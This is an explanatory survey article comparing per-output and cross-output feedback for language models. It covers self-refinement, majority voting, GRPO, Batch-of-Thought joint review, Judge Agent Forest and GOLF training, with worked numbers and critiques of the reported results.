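# Learning from patterns across many language-model outputs, compared with feedback on one output at a time

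## Feedback on one output and feedback on many

The text a large language model writes in reply to a prompt depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers improve both using feedback, which comes from a person or a program judging the model's outputs. Most of this is *per-example feedback*, a score, critique or correction based on only one output. *Cross-output feedback* comes from reading several outputs together and looking for reasoning that recurs in the good ones, errors that recur in the bad ones, and contradictions between answers that each look fine alone. The extra reading takes more time and money, though, and patterns across outputs can be misleading.

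### One output at a time

AppWorld is a set of test tasks in which an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) writes code to run errands in simulated phone, music and payment apps. In one task, the agent had to total some payments involving the user's roommates. It answered 79.0, but the correct figure was 1068.0. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a critique of this failure, summarized below, as a worked example for its *reflector*, the model that reads outputs and writes diagnoses.

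- **Error:** the agent picked out roommates by searching payment descriptions for words like "rent" and "utilities".
- **Cause:** it treated those descriptions as a reliable record of who lives with whom, when the phone's contact list is the place that holds this.
- **Correction:** look up the roommates in the contacts first, then filter the payments by those people.
- **Lesson:** always take identities from the app that actually stores them.

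This is close to the best case for per-example feedback. The reflector has the agent's full *run* (the record of its steps, tool calls and results), a test report and a correct program to compare against. It draws a lesson from one failure, and that lesson applies well beyond the task.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. They prompted the model to point to a specific phrase and propose a specific change. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback was that the loop is slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 could replace it. Specific feedback helped on at least some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

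Mathematics was the exception, with almost no gain from self-criticism. GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of problems both before and after it, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models mostly failed to detect errors, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to repeated tries at a task. After a failed run, a model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note is added to the agent's prompt for the next try. The weights don't change. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent with these notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve trials. Reflexion resembles learning across outputs in that the notes accumulate, usually up to a limit of one to three. However, the model writes each note from the latest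 run and the earlier notes, so it never has two full runs to compare.

### Three wrong answers side by side

Feedback on one output at a time can miss patterns across outputs. In an invented example, an agent gets three counting tasks wrong, and a reflector given only the agent's answer and the correct figure for each task guesses why each answer was wrong.

| Task | Agent's answer | Correct answer | A plausible critique of this answer alone |
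|---|---|---|---|
| Count my playlists | 10 | 23 | The agent left out playlists that friends shared |
| Count my unread messages | 10 | 14 | The agent skipped the archive folder |
| Count my payments this year | 10 | 31 | The agent started from the wrong date |

Each critique fits its own row, but each would lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Reading down the second column makes the cause clear. The apps return results in pages of ten, and the agent reads only the first page.

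The playlist row is based on a second worked critique by Zhang and colleagues, in which an agent found 10 out of 23 playlists. Their reflector can find the fault without seeing other outputs because it has the agent's code and a correct program. So the advantage of reading across outputs depends on how much evidence comes with each one. One output may be enough if it comes with a full run and a reference solution, but a bare answer often won't be.

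### Groups and batches

There are two ways to collect outputs, and they suit different questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield many different *attempts* (also called rollouts). Several attempts at the same prompt make a *group*. Outputs for several different prompts, handled together, make a *batch*, as with the three counting tasks above.

All the outputs in a group are attempts at the same task. If one passes and another fails, the task's difficulty can't explain the difference, and a reader can look for the step where the two diverge. A reader needs a batch of outputs from different tasks to tell whether the mistake is peculiar to that prompt. An error that turns up in playlists, messages and payments alike probably comes from the agent and not from any one task. But a batch mixes easy and hard prompts, so a reader learns much less from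 comparing a success with a failure.

*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes batches, which reduce noise across tasks, from groups, which reduce noise within each task. A developer can use both by collecting several attempts at each of several prompts.

### Run, reflect, update

Most methods that learn from written feedback share a loop, which Vassilyev and colleagues describe in three steps. Let C be the agent's context, meaning the instructions, stored notes and other material it can use while it works. The main part of C is often a *playbook*, a list of lessons in the prompt that changes over time.

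1. **Run.** The agent attempts a task with context C. This yields a run τ and an outcome r, such as pass or fail.
2. **Reflect.** The reflector g reads the run, the outcome and the context, and writes a diagnosis: Δ = g(τ, r, C).
3. **Update.** An editing model f applies the diagnosis to the context: C_new = f(C, Δ).

Then the loop starts again with C_new. In the simplest version, one run leads to one diagnosis and one edit. Pooling can happen at step 2, where the reflector reads several runs in one call, or at step 3, where the reflector still diagnoses each run separately but the editing model receives all the diagnoses at once: C_new = f(C, Δ₁, …, Δₖ). The two designs can fail differently, because in the second the editing model has to reconcile conflicting advice.

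The loop resembles ordinary neural-network training, with the diagnosis in place of the gradient (the calculated direction in which to adjust the weights). Vassilyev and colleagues say the resemblance is only functional. A written diagnosis can be vague, contradictory or wrong in ways that a gradient cannot.

Feedback can change four things. It can change the answers, as in Self-Refine, but then the benefit ends with those answers. It can change the context through a prompt that carries over to later tasks and that people can read and correct. It can change the weights, which takes no room in the prompt but requires training and may make the model lose skills it had. It can also change what people know. For example, a user who has learned that the agent stops counting at ten will check its counts, even if nobody repairs the agent.

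### When pooling helps and when it misleads

A critique of one run tends to pick up that run's oddities, such as an ambiguous word in the task, a tool that timed out, or an unlucky random choice. Across several runs, the oddities differ while a common cause repeats, so an editor that keeps only what recurs will drop most of the noise. Similarly, in statistics, the average of B independent noisy measurements has 1/B of the variance of a single measurement.

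More outputs help less when their errors are not independent. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining many solvers, gives the effective size of a committee of n voters whose errors have correlation γ as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ). At a correlation of 0.1, ten voters are equivalent to about five independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten. Beyond that, more outputs add almost nothing.

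*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed majority voting under the name self-consistency. The method samples many answers to one question and returns the most common. It relies on right reasoning being more likely than wrong reasoning to converge on a single answer. It raised the accuracy of the language model PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

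Suppose instead that a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A vote of three attempts is right about 35% of the time, and a vote of five about 32%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect on hard science problems, where taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer if that answer is the model's most likely one. If the same 60% were spread thinly over many different wrong answers, a large enough vote would almost always be right.

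Wrong answers seem to coincide quite often in practice, both across models and within one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

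Reasoning at length before answering appears to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, using identical weights within each pair. For each problem, he measured the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers would match. This probability rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on the MATH-500 problems, it went from 0.379 to 0.509. Voting did not get measurably worse overall, because the reasoning mode was also wrong less often and the two effects roughly cancelled. But the finding suggests that on the problems that remain hard, agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are correct.

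A critic can therefore learn from errors that share a cause, but a vote can't correct them. If the agent from the table counted the playlists fifteen times, it would probably answer ten every time. The table exposed the fault because it included the correct answers. When a test or reference answer shows which outputs failed, agreement among the failures points to a cause, but without that information the agreement looks like a sign that the answer is correct. A reflector that reads many unmarked outputs has much the same problem as a vote. It can catch answers that contradict each other, but it has little evidence of a mistake they all share.

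### GRPO, a comparison in numbers

The simplest way to compare outputs within a group is by their numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A raw reward is hard to interpret, since a correct answer may only mean that the question was easy, so the training method needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier standard method, trains a second network to estimate that baseline, typically about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

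For each question the model produces G attempts (64 in the original work), and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. Its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative one less likely. In the basic version every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, the good steps along with the bad.

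If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, which add up to 0.75. Dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

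These figures measure an attempt only relative to the others in its group. With rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, a correct attempt gets 0.58, a third of the lone success's figure. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets right on nearly all attempts or wrong on nearly all. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

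Neither version gives the model anything to learn from when all four attempts in a group fail. The rewards are all 0, so their mean is 0 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all four attempts succeed. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts carries no signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that, for groups of eight, this happens to about 43% of groups at p = 0.9 and about 66% at p = 0.95. The formula is symmetrical, so about two thirds of groups also carry no signal when the model solves a question one time in twenty, and those are the questions where it has most to learn. Generating these groups still takes the full amount of compute. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that one remedy is DAPO, which discards them and draws new prompts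 to replace them. This keeps the training batch full but doesn't help the model learn from a question it keeps failing.

Even when a group has a clear winner, the scores don't show why one attempt did better than another. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares this to a judge who tastes a cake, wants more cherries throughout, and writes down only "4/5". In the worked example, one failed attempt may have made an arithmetic error in the last line and another may have misread the question from the start, yet both get −0.58. To address this, *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the group but gives the model its failed attempts back with written critiques.

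## Batch-of-Thought: reviewing answers to different questions together

Written critiques can also pool evidence across different questions without any training. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adapts the usual loop in which one model answers and another criticises. Its critic, called the reflector, sees the answers to several different questions, normally four or eight, in one prompt and comments on each. It gets no answer key or test results, so it is better placed to catch contradictions than mistakes that all the answers share.

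### How the review works

1. **Answer.** The actor takes N questions and answers each one separately, without seeing the others. For question xᵢ it writes an answer aᵢ and a rationale ρᵢ, the reasoning behind the answer. It can use tools such as web search where the task allows them.
2. **Review.** The reflector receives all N questions, answers and rationales in one prompt. For each question it returns a redo flag rᵢ (1 for redo, 0 for accept), a confidence uᵢ between 0 and 1, and a critique cᵢ.
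3. **Redo.** The actor tries the flagged questions again, each with its own critique in the prompt. The reflector then rereads the batch, including the answers it has already accepted. The loop ends when no flags remain, or after five rounds of review.

In symbols, the review step is

{(rᵢ, uᵢ, cᵢ)} = R((x₁, a₁, ρ₁), …, (x_N, a_N, ρ_N))

The baseline, single-answer review, is the same loop with N = 1, so the reflector R judges each (xᵢ, aᵢ, ρᵢ) alone. Yang and colleagues used the same actor, tools and stopping rule for both methods.

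Information can pass from one question to another only through a critique. When the actor redoes question 3, its input doesn't include answers 1, 2 and 4. If answer 1 contains a method that would help, the reflector has to identify it and include it in the critique of answer 3.

### A contradiction and a weak answer

One batch contained two questions about the same situation, in which some children are unvaccinated, which Betty doesn't mind and Mary finds annoying. One question asks which of the two knew that vaccines do not cause autism, and the other asks which believed that they do. The actor answered "Mary" both times. Mary can't hold both beliefs, so at least one answer was wrong. The reflector kept "Mary" for the first question and flagged the second. The actor then changed its second answer to "Betty", which is correct.

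A careful reviewer who saw only the second question and its answer could have caught this error, though Yang and colleagues describe it as invisible from either question alone. The reflector's reason for the correction was that someone annoyed by a lack of vaccination presumably thinks vaccines are safe, which doesn't depend on the first question. Seeing the two answers together revealed a contradiction, which made the error much harder to miss.

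In the other published case, a batch held four science questions. They covered a named organic reaction, genetic inheritance, stem-cell culture and the reactivity of some dienes (molecules with two carbon–carbon double bonds). Three of the answers explained the mechanism behind their conclusion, but the diene answer gave only an order, 4-2-1-3. The reflector accepted the other three and asked for a justification of the diene answer. On its second try, the actor gave the correct order, 3-1-2-4, and explained that the ring in cyclopentadiene holds its double bonds in a position that favours the reaction.

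Genetics and stem cells are unrelated to dienes, so the three good answers helped only by setting a standard that answers should include reasons. An instruction to reject any answer without reasons might have worked as well. This standard also has a weakness, because a wrong answer with a fluent rationale would meet it.

### Accuracy on six datasets

Yang and colleagues tested three models on six datasets. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MedQA has questions from the US medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA has questions about biomedical research. In Winogrande, the model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. In SMS Spam, it picks out junk messages. The sixth is their own collection of 1,793 online sellers, which experts labelled fraudulent or legitimate. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in percent.

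| Dataset | Questions | Actor alone | Single-answer review | Joint review, N = 4 | Joint review, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sellers | 1,793 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA | 448 | 43.9 | 45.9 | 48.8 | 47.1 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| SMS Spam | 1,510 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.7 |

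Batch-of-Thought's headline gain over single-answer review averages 2.6 points. That figure uses whichever batch size did better on each dataset, but someone applying the method to new questions would have to choose a size in advance. With a fixed batch size, most of the average gain remains, about 2.0 points for batches of four and 2.2 for batches of eight. However, batches of four do slightly worse than single-answer review on MedQA.

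The choice of batch size matters more for statistical significance. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. For GPQA it gives p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But that result uses batches of four, the better of the two sizes on those same questions, and a standard correction for trying two sizes would double the p-value to about 0.1. For Winogrande the test gives p = 0.324, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In a separate check with three random seeds, however, joint review scored higher on Winogrande by more than the run-to-run variation.

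The fraud result is more reliable. Yang and colleagues report no significance test for it, but a gain of 4.7 points is a net improvement of about 84 sellers out of 1,793, which chance alone is very unlikely to produce. Comparison also seems most natural for this task, because a shop name or a price can look odd until the reviewer sees how similar sellers present themselves. Yang and colleagues give this as their motivation for the method, but their two worked cases are not from the fraud task and don't show it happening.

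The other two models gained less. Using the better batch size in each case, joint review improved on single-answer review by an average of about 1.0 point for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.7 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. Joint review did better in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and did worse by 0.2 points with Llama on SMS Spam. All three models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a reviewer has less to correct.

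### Cheaper reviews

Joint review also costs less. At GPT-4o's prices, running SMS Spam cost $10.00 with single-answer review and $3.90 with batches of eight. Across the three datasets with published costs, the saving ranged from 29% (Winogrande in batches of four) to 61% (SMS Spam in batches of eight).

Part of this saving comes from including the review instructions once per batch instead of once per answer. Suppose the instructions take T tokens and each question with its answer and rationale takes K tokens. For N answers, single-answer review takes N(T + K) input tokens per round, while joint review takes T + NK, which is (N − 1)T fewer.

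However, tokens that a model reads cost much less than tokens that it writes. Of the $6.10 saved on SMS Spam, only about $0.61 came from the reflector reading less. About $3.94 came from shorter reviews, and the remaining $1.55 came from the actor, which had fewer answers to redo. Most of the saving therefore depends on how the reflector behaves when it gets a batch, and only a small part follows from the arithmetic alone.

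Some of that behaviour may have nothing to do with comparing answers. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues found that putting several questions into one prompt makes reasoning models overthink less. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model of that type, so the effect may not carry over, but a similar one could shorten the reviews and perhaps make the reflector less likely to request changes. Yang and colleagues did not include a control in which the reflector receives eight answers in one prompt and is told to judge each on its own, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in accuracy comes from comparison.

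Batch-of-Thought compares joint review with majority voting. On Winogrande, a vote over three complete single-answer reviews came within 0.14 points of joint review but cost 6.7 times as much.

### Better confidence scores

The reflector's confidence scores also improved. Yang and colleagues used two main measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the scores separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the groups, so lower is better. For example, answers given with 70% confidence add no error if 70% of them are right.

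| Dataset (GPT-4o) | KS, single-answer | KS, joint | ECE, single-answer | ECE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam | 0.360 | 0.633 | 0.104 | 0.063 |
| GPQA | 0.265 | 0.368 | 0.329 | 0.317 |
| Winogrande | 0.376 | 0.442 | 0.035 | 0.013 |

Separation improves a lot on SMS Spam, so a company that sends its least certain cases to a person would catch more of the errors for the same amount of human work. Comparison may explain the improvement, because ranking eight answers against each other is probably easier than giving one an absolute score.

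On GPQA, the confidences remain poorly calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 32 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report that joint review lowers the Brier score on GPQA from 0.441 to 0.402. This score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A reviewer that gave every answer 50% without reading it would do better, scoring 0.25. So on hard science questions, the confidences can help rank the answers but are too inaccurate to use as probabilities.

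### Where joint review did worse

Joint review was less accurate than single-answer review in mathematics and the sciences. These results come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, again with GPT-4o. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points in mathematics (from 86.5% to 85.3%) and 1.1 in the sciences (from 84.3% to 83.2%). It rose by 1.2 points in the humanities, 0.7 in the social sciences and 0.5 in medicine and biology. In mathematics, joint review still scored 9 points higher than the actor alone, which scored 76.3%.

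The mathematics figure understates the losses in some subjects, because the category also includes accounting, microeconomics and logical fallacies, where scores did not change. College mathematics fell from 69.7% to 63.6%, and high-school mathematics from 81.4% to 75.8%. College and high-school physics each lost four points. But not all technical subjects got worse, since statistics, formal logic and machine learning improved. The largest losses were in subjects where the answer usually depends on a long calculation.

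Yang and colleagues suggest that a wrong method can gain false support when it appears in several answers in the batch. That fits the pattern, but they give no example of this and did not measure how often errors coincided. Another possible explanation is that the reflector checks each derivation less carefully when it has several to read. A reviewer has to follow a derivation line by line, and the derivation for a different problem is little help with that.

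The gain can also disappear as batches get larger. On GPQA, accuracy was 45.9% with single-answer review, 48.8% with batches of two or four, about 47% with batches of six to twelve, and 45.6% with batches of sixteen. Batches of sixteen did worse than single-answer review by only about one question in 448, so they gave no benefit but did no clear harm. In batches of eight or more, individual responses on GPQA were about 30% shorter than in batches of four, which suggests that detail gets lost. On SMS Spam, where each item is a short message, accuracy was highest with batches of sixteen, at 92.1%.

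Both kinds of review sometimes lowered Qwen's scores. On PubMedQA, Qwen scored 73.2% as a plain actor with no review, 68.1% with single-answer review and 70.4% with joint review. On SMS Spam, the same three scores were 94.6%, 90.0% and 91.9%. Joint review did less damage than single-answer review, but leaving the first answers alone would have been best. Comparing joint review only with single-answer review would make both results look like successes for joint review, so the comparison should also include the unreviewed answers.

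### How much eight answers are worth

Yang and colleagues connect the losses to correlated errors through a formula from survey sampling. Let eᵢ be 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each answer is right with probability p, each eᵢ has variance v = p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between any two errors in the batch. The variance of the total number of errors then has N terms of size v, one for each answer, and N(N − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair of answers:

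Var(e₁ + … + e_N) = Nv + N(N − 1)rv

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the batch's error rate:

Var(error rate) = v(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With independent errors, a batch of size M would have an error rate with variance v/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the *effective sample size*:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The same formula applies to a committee of voters with correlated errors. For a batch of eight, it gives an effective size of 8/1.7, or about 4.7, when r = 0.1, and 8/4.5, or about 1.8, when r = 0.5. At the higher correlation, going from four answers to eight raises the effective size only from 1.6 to 1.8.

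Based on the formula, Yang and colleagues expect the best results when the questions are moderately similar. Answers to unrelated questions provide little information about the answer under review, and answers to questions that are too alike tend to be wrong together, so each adds little to the others.

N_eff is helpful for thinking about the trade-off, but it is a loose guide to what a reflector can do. It measures how precisely someone who knew which answers were wrong could estimate the actor's error rate from a batch, and the reflector doesn't have that information. The vaccination pair doesn't fit the formula either. Yang and colleagues use the formula on the assumption that r is zero or positive, but when the actor gives the same name to both questions, exactly one answer is right, so the errors are perfectly negatively related. This negative relationship is why the pair, their clearest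 example of a benefit, works.

The setup is also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues define a batch as N independent draws from one distribution of questions, and the actor answers each draw separately, so the errors can't be correlated. Under that definition, r is exactly zero, N_eff equals N, and a reader who already knew everything about the distribution would learn nothing about one answer from the other seven. Yet the formula is meant to describe the effect of a positive r.

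The fix is to draw a topic first and then draw all N questions from it. If the actor gets 90% of questions right on half of the topics and 50% right on the other half, its overall accuracy is 70%, and the variance of a single error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Two errors from the same batch have a covariance equal to the variance of accuracy between topics, which is 0.04. So r = 0.04/0.21 ≈ 0.19, and eight answers are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones. The other answers now carry information, because if several of them look shaky, the topic is probably hard and the reviewer has reason to doubt the rest.

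A real reflector could benefit from reviewing answers together even when the questions are independent, because it has incomplete information about the distribution. One answer's rationale may contain a fact or method that the reflector would otherwise miss.

### Why a proof of improvement allows for losses

Yang and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal reader, joint review can't do worse than single-answer review. A reader of the whole batch has everything that the reader of one answer has, plus the other answers. It can ignore those and report the same confidence as if it had seen only one. Its expected score therefore can't get worse, and it improves if the other answers carry any information about whether the one being judged is right. The result holds for scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, such as the Brier score.

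Language models are not ideal readers, and a model may give weight to a misleading answer simply because it is in the prompt. More material then makes its judgement worse. The proof also covers only the confidence score, not accuracy, which depends on which answers the reflector sends back and what the actor does with the critiques. The losses in mathematics therefore don't contradict the proof.

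For the same reason, it can't support Yang and colleagues' stronger claim that joint review only falls back to the level of single-answer review in unfavourable conditions. College mathematics looks like a counterexample, since joint review scored six points lower than single-answer review there.

### Which questions share a prompt

The simplest way to form batches is to take questions in the order they arrive. Yang and colleagues call this *sequential batching* and used it for their main results. The alternative, *semantic batching*, groups questions by meaning. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses a clustering algorithm to group questions with similar embeddings.

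Semantic batching raised accuracy on fraudulent sellers from 74.0% to 76.8% and on SMS Spam from 88.7% to 90.2%. It made almost no difference on MedQA, PubMedQA and GPQA. The clustering costs only 0.1% to 0.6% as much as the model calls. The main drawback is delay, since a service that handles questions as they come in would have to hold some back until similar ones arrived.

These results don't show the harm that the theory predicts when questions are too similar. They also cast some doubt on one explanation for the decline on GPQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that large batches mix biology, physics and chemistry, which makes the comparisons less useful. If mixing subjects were a serious problem, grouping by meaning should have helped, but accuracy was 48.6% with semantic batching and 48.8% without it. The comparison is not decisive, because a small batch mixes fewer subjects anyway.

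Sequential batching can put related questions in the same batch, because the order of a dataset is not random. Winogrande is the clearest case. Crowd workers wrote its sentences in pairs that differ by a word or two, and the change reverses the answer. In one pair, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to name who always got the easier cases in one sentence and the harder cases in the other. If it gives the same name for both, a reviewer can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing anything about surgeons. The vaccination questions have the same structure.

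Twins are often on adjacent lines in the validation set, with 23 such pairs among the first hundred sentences. Splitting those sentences in order into batches of eight keeps 20 of the pairs together, and batches of four keep 18. Yang and colleagues appear to have used this set, because they report 1,267 sentences, the size TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists for the validation set. They also say they kept the dataset's natural order.

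So the Winogrande result probably overstates the benefit of joint review. The gain was 1.1 points, or about 14 sentences, and corrections to 14 pairs of twins would account for all of it. Semantic batching would also tend to put twins together, since nearly identical sentences have nearly identical embeddings, and it raised the score slightly further, to 89.7%. Shuffling the sentences so that no twins share a batch would show whether twins explain the gain. Yang and colleagues did not test shuffled batches on any dataset, only single-answer review, batches in dataset order and semantic batches.

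Few real workloads contain pairs of questions that must have opposite answers. Some contain cases whose answers constrain each other less strictly, such as two insurance claims about one accident or two reports on the same server, and joint review might be most useful for these.

Batches can also create a privacy problem. If a prompt contains questions from several users, a critique written for one user may reveal something from another's question. This risk is inherent in the method, because the critiques are useful when they carry information between questions. The problem didn't arise in the experiments, where every batch came from a single public dataset. For services with many users, Yang and colleagues advise against batches that cross a trust boundary, such as those that mix different customers' data. This restriction leaves fewer similar questions to compare.

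### Judge Agent Forest

Batch-of-Thought reviews each question alongside the same other questions in every round. In *JAF*, Garg, Cheezum and colleagues (2026) propose Judge Agent Forest, in which a judge reviews one case at a time alongside a few others that change each round. They developed it for cloud security, where one customer may have hundreds of related warnings.

The simplest way to pick companions for a case is to take its nearest neighbours, the cases with the most similar embeddings. This can miss useful links, such as between two machines that do the same job. Garg and colleagues therefore describe a hashing method that gives each case a short code of yes-or-no features, such as whether a server is open to the internet. The system picks the judge's companion cases at random from those with the same or a similar code. It picks again each round, so a mistake the judge misses beside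 one set of companions may be easier to spot beside another. Corrections can also spread from case to case over several rounds.

The study tested only a basic version, with no embeddings or hashing. It covered 315 cloud machines and similar assets, each with 1 to 54 settings that a scanner had marked as risky. The task was to work out which software needed those settings. For each asset, the judge saw four companions whose answers named some of the same software and four chosen at random. The study compared this judge with one that saw no companions.

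After five rounds, the answers from joint review had a higher average acceptance rate and less spread, and the answers reviewed in isolation had not caught up after ten. But acceptance only meant approval by the same model that wrote and judged the answers, with no human labels. The model evaluated each final answer ten times, alongside other answers newly picked by the same method as in joint review. An answer already adjusted to agree with its neighbours would naturally do well on this test, whether or not it was correct. The study therefore supports the claim that joint review makes answers more consistent with one another, but it doesn't show whether more of them are correct.

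## GOLF and GRPO-ROAR: training on a group of attempts

Joint review doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistakes on the next batch. Training on groups of attempts can make an improvement last. GOLF, from Huang and colleagues, deals with groups in which every attempt failed, from which GRPO can't learn. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), by Son, Hong and colleagues, describes GRPO-ROAR, which gives a larger reward to attempts that reached the right answer with reasoning similar to the rest of the group's.

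### How GOLF learns from failures

1. **Sample.** The model writes N attempts at a prompt, normally eight. A judge or an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0 and a critique. For open-ended requests, the judge is a larger language model, and an attempt earns 1 if it beats a reference answer.
2. **Pool.** GOLF puts all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt.
3. **Refine.** The same model reads this prompt and writes N new answers, called refinements, which the judge scores in the same way.
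4. **Insert.** If the group's mean reward is below 1/N and at least one refinement succeeded, GOLF replaces a random failed attempt with a random successful refinement. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is below 1/N only when every attempt has failed.
5. **Train.** GRPO updates the weights using both the attempts and the refinements, with a separate average for each group. The model therefore practises answering and refining together.

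Suppose all eight attempts fail, so every advantage is zero. GOLF then replaces one failure with a successful refinement, so the group has one reward of 1 and seven of 0, with a mean of 0.125. GOLF uses Dr. GRPO, the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the refinement's advantage is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and each remaining failure's is −0.125. Training can now move the model towards the refinement and away from the failures. If all eight refinements fail too, the group still provides no training signal.

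The model wrote the refinement with failed attempts and critiques in its prompt, but it won't have them when it answers a user. GOLF therefore trains it to produce the same text from the question alone. For each token, let u be its probability under the model being trained, without the extra material, divided by its probability under the earlier model, with that material. A token that depends heavily on the critiques has a small u. Ordinarily the training update for a token is proportional to u, so a token with u = 0.01 gets a hundredth of the update that a token with u = 1 gets. GOLF replaces u with u/(u + 0.1), which makes the update proportional to 0.1u/(u + 0.1)². This factor is about 0.083 for both tokens, so the model can learn steps it would hardly ever have tried unaided.

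Huang and colleagues illustrate pooling with a request for ten reasons why AI should not replace humans. The critiques of four attempts found different faults. One list had an unclear reference to a "hallway corridor", another covered emotional intelligence twice, another left out job losses and inequality, and the last contained a stray "sj". The refined list avoided these faults. A model revising only the fourth list would have fixed the typo and removed some overlap, but the critique of that list didn't mention the omission of job losses and inequality.

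### GOLF against Critique-GRPO

The closest method that works from single attempts is Critique-GRPO, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. It also makes refinements only after a whole group has failed, but it bases each one on a single attempt and its critique. In their tests on eight reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.26 with Critique-GRPO, compared with 63.75 with GRPO and 64.46 with Dr. GRPO. They also tested each part's contribution on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, where adding refinements gained only 0.6 points, while giving extra weight to unlikely tokens, much as GOLF does, gained 3.1.

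Huang and colleagues compared the methods on open-ended chat and writing. The table gives the average of six scores from five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| GRPO with the same kind of reward | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.92 | 66.96 |
| GOLF | 50.19 | 69.26 |

Nearly half of GOLF's average lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama comes from one score. The AlpacaEval benchmark reports a plain win rate and one adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. GOLF's adjusted rate is 69.67 and Critique-GRPO's is 43.31, which accounts for 4.4 of the 9.3 points between their averages. Without that score, GOLF's average lead would be 5.9 points.

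The 69.67 also looks odd. The adjustment added 16 points to GOLF's plain win rate but changed no other model's by more than about six. Huang and colleagues put GOLF's final lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval at 12.7% when they describe their training curves, but the scores in their table imply 61%. Their percentages for two other benchmarks don't match the table either, so the cause is unclear. The more modest Qwen result doesn't show this anomaly.

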